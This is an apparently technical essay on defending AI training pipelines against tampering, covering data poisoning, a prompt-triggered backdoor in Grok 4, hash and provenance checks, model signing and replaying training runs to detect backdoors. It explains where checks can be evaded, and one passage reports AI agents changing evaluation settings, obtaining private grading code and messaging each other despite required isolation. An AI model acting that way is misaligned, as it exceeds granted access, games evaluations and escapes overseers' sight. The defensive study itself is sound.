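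In an earlier blog post, Banerjee also put data first but called the evidence of harm from poisoned pretraining data mixed. Banerjee knew of no successful attempt to give a model a meaningful political slant this way. Banerjee's best example of a backdoor was Grok 4, which had trained on social media posts full of Pliny the Liberator's instructions for getting around safety restrictions. A short prompt containing Pliny's name could then remove the restrictions. Banerjee thought this was unintentional, unlike the DeepSeek R1 case in the later report. An accident like this shows that training on public internet text can create a backdoor in a commercial model, but not that an attacker can control the result.

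Past software attacks suggest that checking code matters more than checking data. Even the xz attackers, who hid most of their code in data files, needed a script to activate it. In a training pipeline, a change to the loading code could substitute a different dataset after the hash check. Cesarano and Monperrus's package count roughly indicates how many places such a change could come from.

Whether data or code is the better route for an attacker depends on their access. An outsider can publish text but cannot control whether a company collects it, whether it passes the filters or what the model learns from it. Somebody who controls a package or an employee's account can choose what the model trains on. Outsiders therefore probably use data more often, and an attacker who is already inside can probably tamper more precisely by changing code.

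Code is the better place for a defender to start. Established tools can verify definitively that a run uses the approved code, settings and files, but no filter can confirm that trillions of tokens are free of tampering. The data checks also depend on the code, since every filter is a program that somebody could change.

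## Protecting the machines that run training and recording what they did

A check of SolarWinds' source code before or after the Orion build would have found the correct file, because SUNSPOT swapped in the backdoored version only during compilation. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a file can change after someone checks it and before a program uses it.

The same trick would work on a training job. Suppose a company checks the hash of its data filter at 9:00 and a job loads the filter at 9:05. If an intruder replaces the file at 9:04 and restores it at 9:06, neither the 9:00 check nor a second check at 10:00 would detect the change.

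To close the gap, the job has to check the copy it will use. It can read the file into memory once, hash that copy, and run it without going back to the disk. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, similarly recommends checking a finished model's signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory. Neither precaution helps if the intruder controls the whole machine, because they can alter the memory or the program that does the checking.

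### The gap in a run that lasts for weeks

The main training stage of Olmo 3 took more than six weeks. During a run that long, the job repeatedly accesses its stored files, and each access gives an intruder another chance to swap one.

| What the job uses | When it reads it | Does one hash check at the start cover it? | What would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and packages | At launch and after every restart | Only until the first restart | Starting every time from the same software image and checking its hash |
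| Starting checkpoint | At launch | Yes, if the job hashes the copy it loads | The same check |
| Training data | Throughout the run | Only if nobody can change the stored files | Hashing each chunk as the job reads it |
| Settings | At launch, and in some jobs again later | Only the settings read at launch | Approving and logging every change |
| Later checkpoints | After every failure | No, because they do not exist yet | Signing each one when the job saves it and checking it on reloading |
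| Weights in memory | At every update | No | No established method |

For data, the company can still make its list of hashes at the start, as long as the job checks each chunk against the list as it reads it. If the job checks the files only on the first day, up to six weeks can pass between checking a file and reading it, and any change made in that time would go undetected.

Settings are harder to protect because some changes are legitimate. Engineers may lower the learning rate when a run becomes unstable, or add new data partway through. A hash would show that something had changed but not whether the change was authorised.

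On a large cluster, checkpoints give an intruder the most chances to tamper, because frequent failures can make a job reload them dozens of times a day. The job should compute each checkpoint's hash from the weights in its memory while saving them. If a separate program hashes the file a minute later, an intruder could replace the file first, and the company would then sign the replacement.

Banerjee and Aarne note that the weights in memory change so often during training that there is no stable reference hash to compare them with, and they call for more research on the problem. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so a company can regularly check that the model serving its customers matches the approved one.

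### Isolation, approvals and logs

SUNSPOT restarted whenever the build server booted, so it could wait for the next Orion build. If SolarWinds had created a new virtual machine for each build and deleted it afterwards, the intruders would have had to break in again every time or tamper with the template for new machines.

A training cluster can work in a similar way, reinstalling each machine from an approved image before a job starts and whenever a replacement joins. But checkpoints and any stored copies of processed data have to survive the reinstall, and an intruder who alters those files can carry the tampering over to clean machines. At its strictest level, SLSA requires that a build give the same output whether or not it reuses stored intermediate results. A company could apply that rule to processed data by preparing a sample again and comparing the hashes. Checking a checkpoint this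 way would take a lot of computing, since the company would have to repeat the training.

Two-person approval works best if the software that starts jobs enforces it, by refusing to launch a job or promote a checkpoint unless the request has two valid signatures. Relying only on access settings is risky because, according to SLSA, they are very hard to keep correct and people usually end up with permissions they should not have. SLSA therefore also asks for signed evidence about each artifact.

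An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can delete the logs stored on it, so each machine should immediately send its log entries to separate storage that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. Write-once drives, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for datasets, would also work for logs.

Recording everything would be impractical. Banerjee and Aarne expect a major storage problem from a full record, which might include the weights, optimizer state, random seeds and data for every update. A model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 600,000 updates would take 36 petabytes, not counting the optimizer state.

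A SHA-256 hash of each version of the weights would take 32 bytes, or about 19 megabytes for the whole run, though computing it so often would slow training. Nobody can recover weights from a hash, so the company would still need some full checkpoints. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing outsourced training, kept full evidence only every 2,000 updates. In a test on the language model Qwen3, this cut storage by a factor of nearly 2,000.

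An intruder on a research cluster may be an AI agent that the company is running. According to an OpenAI account quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), five of OpenAI's agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July 2026, building on other agents' earlier work. They changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an OpenAI cybersecurity test from the same month. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board.

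Companies use evaluations to help decide which checkpoint to release, so evaluation settings need the same hash checks and approvals as training code. Agents should not run on machines that can reach the settings or the code.

### How attackers published a malicious LiteLLM

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated pipeline always installed and ran the latest version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give the company's understanding of what happened next.

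1. The compromised scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that published new releases.
2. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing packages, and the scanner could read them.
3. The attackers used the stolen credentials to publish versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI on 24 March.

The two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they searched a user's computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used for remote logins, then sent what they found to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's. Schaumann's security mailing list notice, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), says the malicious code also installed a backdoor. On a training machine, stolen cloud credentials might give an attacker access to stored datasets and checkpoints.

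Accounts differ on what signatures would have shown. Cesarano and Monperrus treat the malicious release as built and validly signed by LiteLLM's own pipeline. But LiteLLM reported that initial evidence suggested the attackers had bypassed its official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM did not mention a valid signature in either of its accounts, and it began signing its Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, only after the attack.

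If the company is right, the LiteLLM attack resembles the Codecov attack more than SolarWinds. A signed record of how each release was built could have exposed the malicious packages, because the official pipeline had not built them, but only if PyPI or the users had insisted on seeing it.

LiteLLM has since started moving its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments and replacing the permanent credentials with short-lived ones. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of the packages its pipeline uses. The company compared the contents of 20 earlier PyPI versions with its repository to check whether they were safe, and all of them matched.

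### SLSA's levels

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which inputs, process and machine produced an artifact. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification defines four levels in its *Build* track, which covers these records.

| Level | What it requires | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the artifact was built, which need not be signed | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
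| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Changes made after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Level 3 depends on separating the control plane, which starts each build and writes the record, from the build steps, the commands a project's programmers choose. A malicious build step should not be able to read the signing key, edit the record or leave anything behind for the next build. This separation is meant to prevent exposure like LiteLLM's, where a scanner that ran as a build step could read publishing credentials.

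SLSA level 3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder. Each build machine would have disappeared after one build, so the intruders would have had to compromise the platform that creates the machines. SLSA also treats an archive of source files as a package built from another source, so a release tarball like the one for xz needs its own record. If distributions had accepted only tarballs that a hosted platform had made from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the extra script in the repository, where others might have noticed it.

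Model training fits the specification less well:

- **Data may be missing from the record.** Level 3 requires a complete list of the parameters that people set, but only a best-effort list of dependencies, the category that includes files a job fetches while running. A training job could therefore have a valid level 3 record that leaves out a dataset.
- **Changes during a run must appear in the record.** The platform may not offer a way to influence a build from outside unless it records every use. A job that accepts new data halfway through would fail this requirement if the record showed only the original settings.
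- **The job may supply the hash of its own result.** SLSA allows the build steps to report the names and hashes of the files they produce, even at level 3.

A possible fourth level might require a complete list of dependencies and builds that fetch nothing unexpected, but SLSA has not adopted one.

### Linking the steps and signing the model

A SLSA record describes one build, whereas in-toto, an older framework, connects the steps of a whole pipeline. In-toto's *Getting started* guide explains that the project's owner first signs a plan called a layout. The layout names each step, the keys of the people or systems allowed to carry it out, and the files it should use and produce. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record called a link, which contains the hashes of those files.

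Somebody checking the result compares the links with the layout. DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*, a guide from another software project, lists the main checks as whether the right people signed, whether every required step took place, and whether the files leaving one step match the files entering the next. If the filtering step produced a dataset whose hash begins with 5d1e, the training step must have received a dataset with the same hash. If someone swapped the dataset in storage between the two steps, the hashes would not match.

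The tool might not detect a file swapped during a step. It records the hashes of the input files before the step's main command runs, so an intruder could replace a file after that and restore it before the step ended. The links would still match, just as SolarWinds' source code matched its repository after the build.

in-toto's *Specifications* page lists version 1.0 as the stable version of this design. It also lists version 1.0 of a separate Attestation Framework, a general format for signed claims about software. SLSA recommends that format for its own records, so a company does not have to choose between the two.

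OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the finished model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A released model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signing program computes a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. If someone combines genuine weights with an altered tokenizer, verification fails.

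The list also makes very large models easier to handle. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a computer can hash many files, or parts of one file, at the same time, and that users can check just the files they need. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

In 2025, an OMS signature did not yet record the training data or hardware, but Maruseac and colleagues hoped to add both. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training finishes, because an insider could alter it before publication. It considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

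The coalition also warns that attackers can steal long-lived signing keys. It cites SolarWinds, but the intruders there did not need the key. The LiteLLM attack better illustrates the danger of long-lived credentials, although the attackers stole publishing passwords rather than signing keys.

### Checking the record of a fine-tuning run

Imagine that a company fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. It uses 40,000 examples, goes through them twice in batches of 64, and so makes 1,250 updates. One machine fails along the way. The control plane signs a record like this when the job ends:

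| Entry | Recorded value | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Hash 9c41… | The checkpoint the company approved for fine-tuning |
| Training code | Repository version 7be2… | The version that reviewers accepted |
| Software image | Hash e08a… | The list of approved images |
| Dataset | Hash 5d1e… | The hash in the filtering step's signed link |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.00001, seed 42, two passes | The request that two people approved |
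| Restart | At update 900, from checkpoint b37c… | The hash logged when the job saved that checkpoint |
| Changes during the run | None | The cluster's write-once log |
| Approvals | Two employees' signatures | The list of people allowed to approve jobs |
| Result | List of file hashes, with combined hash 16fd… | The files that the company is about to load |

The verifier, which can be an automatic program, first checks that the signature on the record is valid and that the key belongs to a cluster the company trusts. It then checks each entry and rejects the model if any fails to match. For the last entry, it recomputes the hashes from the model's files just before loading them.

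These checks would catch several attacks. If somebody replaced the dataset before the job began, its hash would differ from the one in the filtering step's link. If somebody replaced the checkpoint during the restart, it would no longer match the log. If an engineer trained the approved model for a few more hours on a private file, the new weights would not match the approved record.

An intruder on the training machine could wait until the job had hashed a chunk of data, then change the chunk in memory. The record would correctly list the approved dataset, and every check would pass.

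### Whether a compromised cluster can issue valid records

An attacker who has taken over a legitimate training cluster can produce a backdoored checkpoint with a valid provenance record. Cesarano and Monperrus, writing in April 2026, consider this a basic limit of provenance records for models. A mismatch between the checkpoint's hash and a second run's would not prove tampering, because honest runs usually differ too. In their view, SLSA and in-toto only move the problem, because users must now trust whoever signs the record.

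SolarWinds supports the argument and shows that it also applies to ordinary software. A record of the Orion build could have truthfully named the correct version of the source code while the finished program contained SUNBURST. Checking a training run by repeating it is harder than checking a software build that way, but it is possible. Su and colleagues repeat parts of a run and accept small differences within a range measured on honest runs.

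How much an attacker can falsify also depends on which part of the cluster they control. If the platform meets SLSA level 3, an attacker who controlled only the training machines could not sign a false record or change the code version listed in the record. They would have to tamper with the job while it was running, as in the example above. An attacker who also controlled the control plane could write any record they liked.

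Records from separate systems make that second kind of attack harder to hide. For example, the storage servers could keep a signed log of the hash of every chunk they send to a training job. If the control plane's records showed that the job had used only the approved dataset, an auditor could check them against that log. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly says that attackers must compromise several parties to hide their involvement. Separate records help only if different administrators run the systems, and they would not reveal a change made in the training machine's memory.

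Cesarano and Monperrus also write that SLSA and in-toto can describe only predictable steps with a single parent, which would rule out a model merged from several checkpoints. That seems overstated, since SLSA defines a build as turning a set of inputs into a set of outputs. A record for the merged K2-Horizon model could list all five specialist versions. Their objection that the formats leave out decisions is stronger, because a record can list every input without showing why a company released one checkpoint instead of another, or who lowered the pass mark.

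They suggest hardware-backed attestation as one option. A processor with this feature contains a secret key that its manufacturer installed. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes. A separate server compares them with the approved values and only then releases the key that decrypts the training data. Some processors also protect a job's memory from the machine's own administrators, which is meant to prevent the change in memory that the fine-tuning record did not show.

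Attestation covers only the software that the processor measures. SUNSPOT ran as a separate program on an otherwise normal Windows server, so hashing the operating system alone would not have revealed it. Like any hash check, attestation also cannot show that the approved code and data are harmless.

Su and colleagues call hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", citing research that found remaining risks from the processor's design and the host computer. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote that attestation did not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. In a run on thousands of accelerators, each one contributes to every update, so the protection would have to cover all of them and the connections between them.

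## Repeating a build or a training run to detect tampering

A company that does not fully trust its build server can build the same software on a second machine and compare the results. At SolarWinds, a second server without SUNSPOT would have compiled the genuine InventoryManager.cs and produced an Orion component without the backdoor. Comparing that component's hash with the official one's would have revealed a mismatch without anyone having to read the code or recognise the malware.

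### How a second build exposes a swapped file

The comparison is useful only if two untampered builds of the same source code produce the same file, and many do not. A compiler may write the time or the name of the folder it ran in into the program. If one server builds Orion at 14:02 and another at 14:09, the hashes of the two files can differ even though nobody tampered with either build.

A reproducible build removes these harmless differences. The programmers set the recorded time to a constant, put the files in a fixed order, and specify the exact compiler and settings, so that the same source always gives a bit-for-bit identical program. Any remaining mismatch is worth investigating.

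The two servers also have to be independent. The SolarWinds intruders had stolen credentials and could have installed SUNSPOT on any build server those credentials gave them access to. Two servers with the same malware would have produced matching backdoored programs.

After the attack, SolarWinds built this kind of comparison into a new build system with three environments. The company described the finished design, the Next-Generation Build System, in June 2022. Each build environment exists for one task and then destroys itself. The builds are deterministic, and the system keeps a permanent record of every step.

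To avoid detection, an intruder would now have to make the same change in all three environments. But Orion's source code is private, so only SolarWinds can compare the builds, and customers have to take the company's word for the result, whereas anyone can rebuild an open-source program. Matching builds also would not reveal a malicious change already made to the source code, since all three would contain it.

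### Why rebuilding xz would have reproduced the backdoor

A second build of xz from the release tarball would also have run the altered script and produced the same backdoored liblzma, and people might have taken the matching hashes as a sign that the library was safe.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building xz from two different starting points. He helps develop NixOS, a Linux distribution that had shipped the malicious version to its users. The check has three steps:

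1. The distribution builds xz from the maintainer's tarball, as usual.
2. It builds xz again from the archive that GitHub generates directly from the repository.
3. It compares the two compiled copies of liblzma and raises an alarm if they differ.

Comparing the tarball directly with the repository would raise too many false alarms, because many tarballs contain legitimate extra files. These files normally don't change the compiled program, so comparing the programs built from the tarball and the repository avoids most of those false alarms.

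NixOS could not just stop using the tarball, because building xz from the repository requires Autoconf, and building Autoconf requires xz. The tarball avoids this circular dependency because it contains a script that Autoconf has already generated. The second build in Malka's proposal happens once both tools are available.

Malka tried the check on a clean version of xz and then on the backdoored version 5.6.1, and both times the two copies of liblzma were identical. The backdoored version produced no difference because the attackers' script checked for signs of a Debian or Red Hat package build, found none on NixOS, and did not modify the build.

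He then set the variable the script checked for and repeated the test. This time the copy built from the tarball was 258 kilobytes and the copy built from the repository was 210. The larger file also contained a function, _get_cpuid, that researchers had already linked to the backdoor.

The check detects only changes that affect the finished program, so it would not have found the backdoor on NixOS itself, as Malka concedes. Debian or Fedora would have had a better chance of finding it, because their package builds met the script's conditions for inserting it. If Debian had compared the exact file it was about to ship, the script could have avoided detection only by leaving the backdoor out of that file.

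The proposal has other weaknesses:

- **Both builds trust the repository.** If Jia Tan had put the altered script there, both builds would have run it.
- **The second build trusts GitHub.** Malka considers a break-in at GitHub far less likely than a dishonest maintainer.
- **The package has to be reproducible.** Malka rebuilt the basic tools from 17 versions of NixOS's package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. xz was reproducible every time, but in 12 of the versions one or two other packages were not. The compiler GCC was a persistent exception until 2021.
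- **The second build uses tools that depend on the first copy of xz.** A backdoor in that copy could, in theory, tamper with the second build to make the results match. Malka thinks such an attack would be extremely complex.

### When the compiler is compromised

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a more general form of this last problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He imagined a compiler with two hidden functions. It adds a backdoor when it compiles the login program, and it copies both functions into any new version of itself that it compiles.

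The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, so anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong. Because each rebuild uses the compromised compiler, ten independent rebuilds would produce ten identical compromised compilers.

In 2005 the computer scientist David Wheeler published a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler from an unrelated developer. Suppose that a company suspects compiler A and also has compiler B:

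1. The company compiles A's source code with B. The result, A1, should behave just as A's source code specifies, but its machine instructions will differ from A's because B generates instructions in its own way.
2. It compiles A's source code again, this time with A1, to get A2.
3. It compiles the same source code with A itself, to get A3.
4. It compares A2 with A3.

If A has not been tampered with, A and A1 are two translations of the same source code, so they should produce identical output, and A2 should match A3 bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's hidden functions, A3 will contain them but A2 will not. Compiler B can be slow or even flawed, as long as it does not contain the same hidden functions.

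Programmers can also reduce how much code they have to trust at the start. Malka describes a process in which a tiny program builds a simple tool, which builds a more capable one, and so on up to a modern compiler. The Guix project, which develops another Linux distribution, starts from a 357-byte program.

Wheeler's test relies on two different compilers leading to exactly the same file. Repeating a training run on a different type of chip, the equivalent test for a model, would normally produce different weights even without tampering.

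### Why two training runs rarely match

Developers can fix many of the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, by reusing the same seed. Rounding is harder to control. Imagine a calculator that keeps only three significant digits, and use it to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- Adding from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which the calculator rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
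- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which the calculator rounds to 101.

Computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 32-bit format. Adding one millionth to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives zero, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million first and then adding one millionth gives one millionth.

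The order of additions varies because an accelerator splits each large sum among many small processors. In the fastest method, each processor adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes. Small delays, such as in fetching data from memory, can change the order in which they finish, so the same chip can give slightly different totals on two runs.

Results can also vary between types of chip, because chips differ in their number of processors and amount of fast memory, and the software divides the work differently to suit each. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, found that the order of additions has the greatest effect on the exact result. The precision of the partial sums and when the chip rounds them also matter.

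If two training runs differ in the last digit of one weight, their next predictions differ slightly, and so do their next updates. The difference between their weights grows over hundreds of thousands of updates. The resulting models may score equally well on tests and still answer some questions differently.

### Evidence that training can repeat exactly

Work from 2026 shows that developers can make training repeatable if they accept some drawbacks. Cesarano and Monperrus, however, wrote in April 2026 that "training is inherently non-reproducible", which fits ordinary training software.

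The largest example comes from DeepSeek (2026), whose V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wrote training software that gives bit-for-bit identical results. The software gives each processor its own storage space and then adds up the partial sums in a fixed order, whereas processors would normally update a running total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's standard software for matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in training.

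DeepSeek reports that its deterministic software has "minimal performance overhead" but gives no percentage. It made the software deterministic mainly for debugging, since engineers can more easily find the cause of a sudden jump in the model's error if they can reproduce it. Its work shows that deterministic software is practical for a very large model, but repeating the entire run as a security check would still mean processing another 33 trillion tokens.

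Qiang and colleagues measured the slowdown more precisely in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Its deterministic mode makes processors wait their turn to add to a total, which reduced the speed of one stage of the calculation by up to 37.9%. They then rearranged the work so that the processors started on different blocks and spent less time waiting, which made that stage up to 1.28 times as fast as in the original deterministic mode. The slowdown for a whole training run would be smaller, because making most other operations deterministic slows them only slightly.

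Yang and colleagues modified Triton, a language for writing accelerator programs, to perform additions in a fixed order. Of 27 test programs, 19 ran within 10% of their speed without the fixed order.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pretraining because the model generates much of its own training material. A verifier has to reproduce both the model's answers and the updates that followed. The answers can depend on what else the server is doing, because the software uses different calculation methods for different workloads. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the workload changed a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

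Xin and colleagues fixed the few values that made the choice of method depend on the workload. Models with up to 70 billion weights then reproduced their answers bit for bit. In their training tests, generating an answer took 3% longer per token, and a full training step took up to 18% longer.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) calls full reproducibility "difficult but not impossible" and cites earlier research that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial. The word "inherently" in Cesarano and Monperrus's claim therefore seems too strong. A developer who prepares in advance can repeat a training run exactly on a fixed set-up, although training does not repeat exactly by default and nobody can make an unprepared run repeatable afterwards.

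### Repeating a run on someone else's machines

A fixed set-up means the same types of chip and the same software versions. PyTorch, a popular training framework, guarantees its deterministic mode only within one release on one platform, according to Yang and colleagues. Even updating the software that controls the chips can change the last digits of a result. Restarting on fewer machines might too, because the job would divide its sums differently.

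A developer can most easily keep the set-up fixed by repeating the run on the original cluster, but an intruder who controls that cluster could tamper with both runs. An outside auditor is more independent but less likely to have the same equipment.

| Where the replay happens | What the verifier can compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's original cluster | Hashes, if the software is deterministic | An intruder on the cluster could alter both runs |
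| A separate cluster with the same chips and software | Hashes, if the software is deterministic | Few organisations have enough identical equipment |
| Different types of chip | Hashes if the trainer recorded its rounding, otherwise approximate results | Researchers have tested exact matching only on small models, and approximate checks may miss small changes |

A large developer could replay a training run on a second cluster with identical equipment and different administrators, an arrangement similar to SolarWinds' separate build environments. If the first cluster had been compromised and had issued a valid provenance record for a backdoored model, the replay on the clean cluster would reveal the tampering by producing a different hash.

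An outsider also needs the training data, code, settings and seeds, which most leading companies keep private. The highest level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework calls for 17 components, including the raw data and intermediate checkpoints. Hatta notes that even if a developer published everything, someone who retrained the model could still get different weights.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

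Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made training repeat exactly on different types of chip. Their method is meant for a customer who pays a company to train a model, then asks an independent auditor to check the work.

The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs, then round after each layer. Differences between chips' results start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to do so when a value falls near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down.

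Suppose both sides round to whole numbers. The trainer's chip calculates 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the auditor's calculates 2.5001, which rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

If the auditor copied every rounding decision the trainer made, it would introduce new errors. For example, if the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both values round to 3. But the trainer rounded down, and if the auditor also rounded down, it would get 2. The trainer therefore marks values that are already close to the rounded number as "ignore".

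If the final models still differ, the auditor has to find where the two runs diverged. Each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing every checkpoint, then repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until one hash covers the whole run.

With eight checkpoints, the search might go like this:

1. The hashes that cover the whole run differ.
2. The hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4 match, so the first difference must be in checkpoints 5 to 8.
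3. The hashes that cover checkpoints 5 and 6 differ.
4. The hashes of checkpoint 5 match, so the runs diverged between checkpoints 5 and 6.

A judge with little computing power can then settle the dispute by repeating training from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 6. Each comparison halves the range, so a run with 1,000 checkpoints needs only about ten comparisons. The search also protects an honest trainer, since an auditor has to show exactly where the trainer went wrong.

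Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three types of NVIDIA chip. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pair of chips produced identical weights. With the method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage was the main drawback. After compression, the rounding record took up at least 91 megabytes per update for ResNet-50 and 18 megabytes for GPT-2. At that rate, 10,000 updates to GPT-2 would need 180 gigabytes. Nearly all of the record would go unused, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per update.

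A dishonest trainer could try to influence the model by choosing which way to round in close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not insert an arbitrary backdoor this way, because they would still have to use the approved data and settings, and close cases are rare. They left a full analysis to future work and had not yet adapted the method to training across many machines, which the largest models require.

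Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need for a trusted auditor, but they are much slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one update of an image model with 10 million weights. Their own method took about six seconds per update on a comparable task.

### Accepting small differences

Another approach is to accept small differences in the weights and look for larger ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, repeated selected segments of a run and measured how far the resulting weights were from the reported ones. They chose the segments with a test of memorization, which takes less compute. A model predicts a text unusually well straight after training on it, so a checkpoint that shows no such effect may not come from the reported data.

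The memory tests increased a run's computation by as little as 1.3%. They can detect when a trainer leaves out data it reported, but not when it adds unreported data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Repeating a segment of the run can reveal unreported data if there is enough of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, including the small additions that insert backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning.

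Su and colleagues developed a more sensitive check in 2026, based on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a change to each weight would affect the model's error, and the optimizer uses it to calculate the next update. The verifier repeats a segment of training from a stored checkpoint and gets weights slightly different from the trainer's. It then computes the gradients of both versions of the model on the same batch of data and compares them.

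To decide how much difference to allow, someone first repeats a short stretch of honest training on several types of chip. In the attack tests, the researchers set the limits at three times the differences they had measured. They compared the full range of differences because an average could hide a large change to a few numbers.

The tests covered ten types of NVIDIA and AMD accelerators, as well as language and image models, including a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3. The check caught trainers who skipped data, reused old updates, calculated with fewer digits or altered the data. It also withstood an attack designed to stay within the limits. When the researchers reused limits from one setup on another, the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

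The whole system kept the extra computation to 14.3%, partly because verifiers repeated only a random selection of segments. Compared with recording every rounding decision, it reduced the extra computation by a factor of 4.75 and the storage by a factor of about 1,150.

Exact replay is still better at finding very small changes. If a trainer secretly adds one document to a batch, the weights will almost certainly change and the hashes will not match. A gradient check might not distinguish the change from normal variation. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiment, would make up about 0.02% of one of Olmo 3's 8-million-token batches. Su and colleagues do not aim to detect every deviation, and it is uncertain whether their check would detect this one.

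### How many segments to replay

Repeating only part of a run saves money but may miss the part that was altered. If an attacker altered one of a run's 1,000 segments and a verifier repeats 50 chosen at random, the verifier has a 5% chance of repeating the altered one.

If the verifier picks 50 of 1,000 segments at random, it has a 95% chance of missing any given segment. If the attacker altered ten segments, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.95^10, or 60%, so the verifier has about a 40% chance of picking at least one. For *k* altered segments, the exact chance of picking at least one is 1 − C(1000 − *k*, 50) ÷ C(1000, 50), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*.

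| Segments replayed | One altered | Ten altered | Fifty altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 950 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that a replay always exposes an altered segment, and that the trainer cannot predict which segments the verifier will choose. Su and colleagues meet the second condition by making the trainer submit hashes of its checkpoints before the verifier selects segments at random.

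Spot checks work well against a trainer who cheats to save money, because skipping work in one segment out of 1,000 saves almost nothing. Su and colleagues also require a deposit, which the trainer loses if it fails a check. An intruder who wants to plant a backdoor has no deposit to lose and may need to alter only one segment. All 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would fit into a single Olmo 3 batch, although those researchers spread them through the run, and concentrating them in one batch might have a different effect.

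Finding a single altered segment with 95% certainty would mean replaying 950 of the 1,000 segments, which would take nearly as much compute as training the model again. For Olmo 3's main stage, replaying 50 segments would take about two days on 1,024 accelerators, and replaying 950 would take about 38 days. The developer would also have to keep 1,000 checkpoints. For a model with 30 billion weights, the weights alone would fill about 60 terabytes across all the checkpoints.

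A developer can improve the odds of detecting tampering by always replaying the segments around restarts and manual changes, and choosing other segments at random. Restarts and manual changes give an intruder the best opportunity to swap a file. The developer could also replay short stages such as fine-tuning in full, because they take very little compute compared with pretraining.

### Why a perfect replay can repeat an attack

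A replay checks whether the trainer followed the recorded procedure with the recorded inputs. If the approved data is poisoned, honest training will produce a poisoned model, and so will every exact repetition. Su and colleagues' system takes the declared dataset as given, much as a Debian rebuild would have taken the xz tarball as given.

Preparing the whole dataset a second time from the original web crawl, on separate machines, can help with part of this problem. A mismatch between the two versions could reveal that somebody had added documents or altered a filter along the way.

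If the poisoned pages were already in the crawl and passed the approved filters, both datasets would contain them. An auditor who then repeated the entire training run exactly would get the same backdoored weights, with a matching hash.

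## Testing a finished model for a backdoor and recovering if one is found

If poisoned data gets through every filter and every hash matches, the developer can still test the model itself. This is much harder than testing software. Once analysts had a suspect file from SolarWinds or xz, they could take it apart and work out what it did.

### Reading code and reading weights

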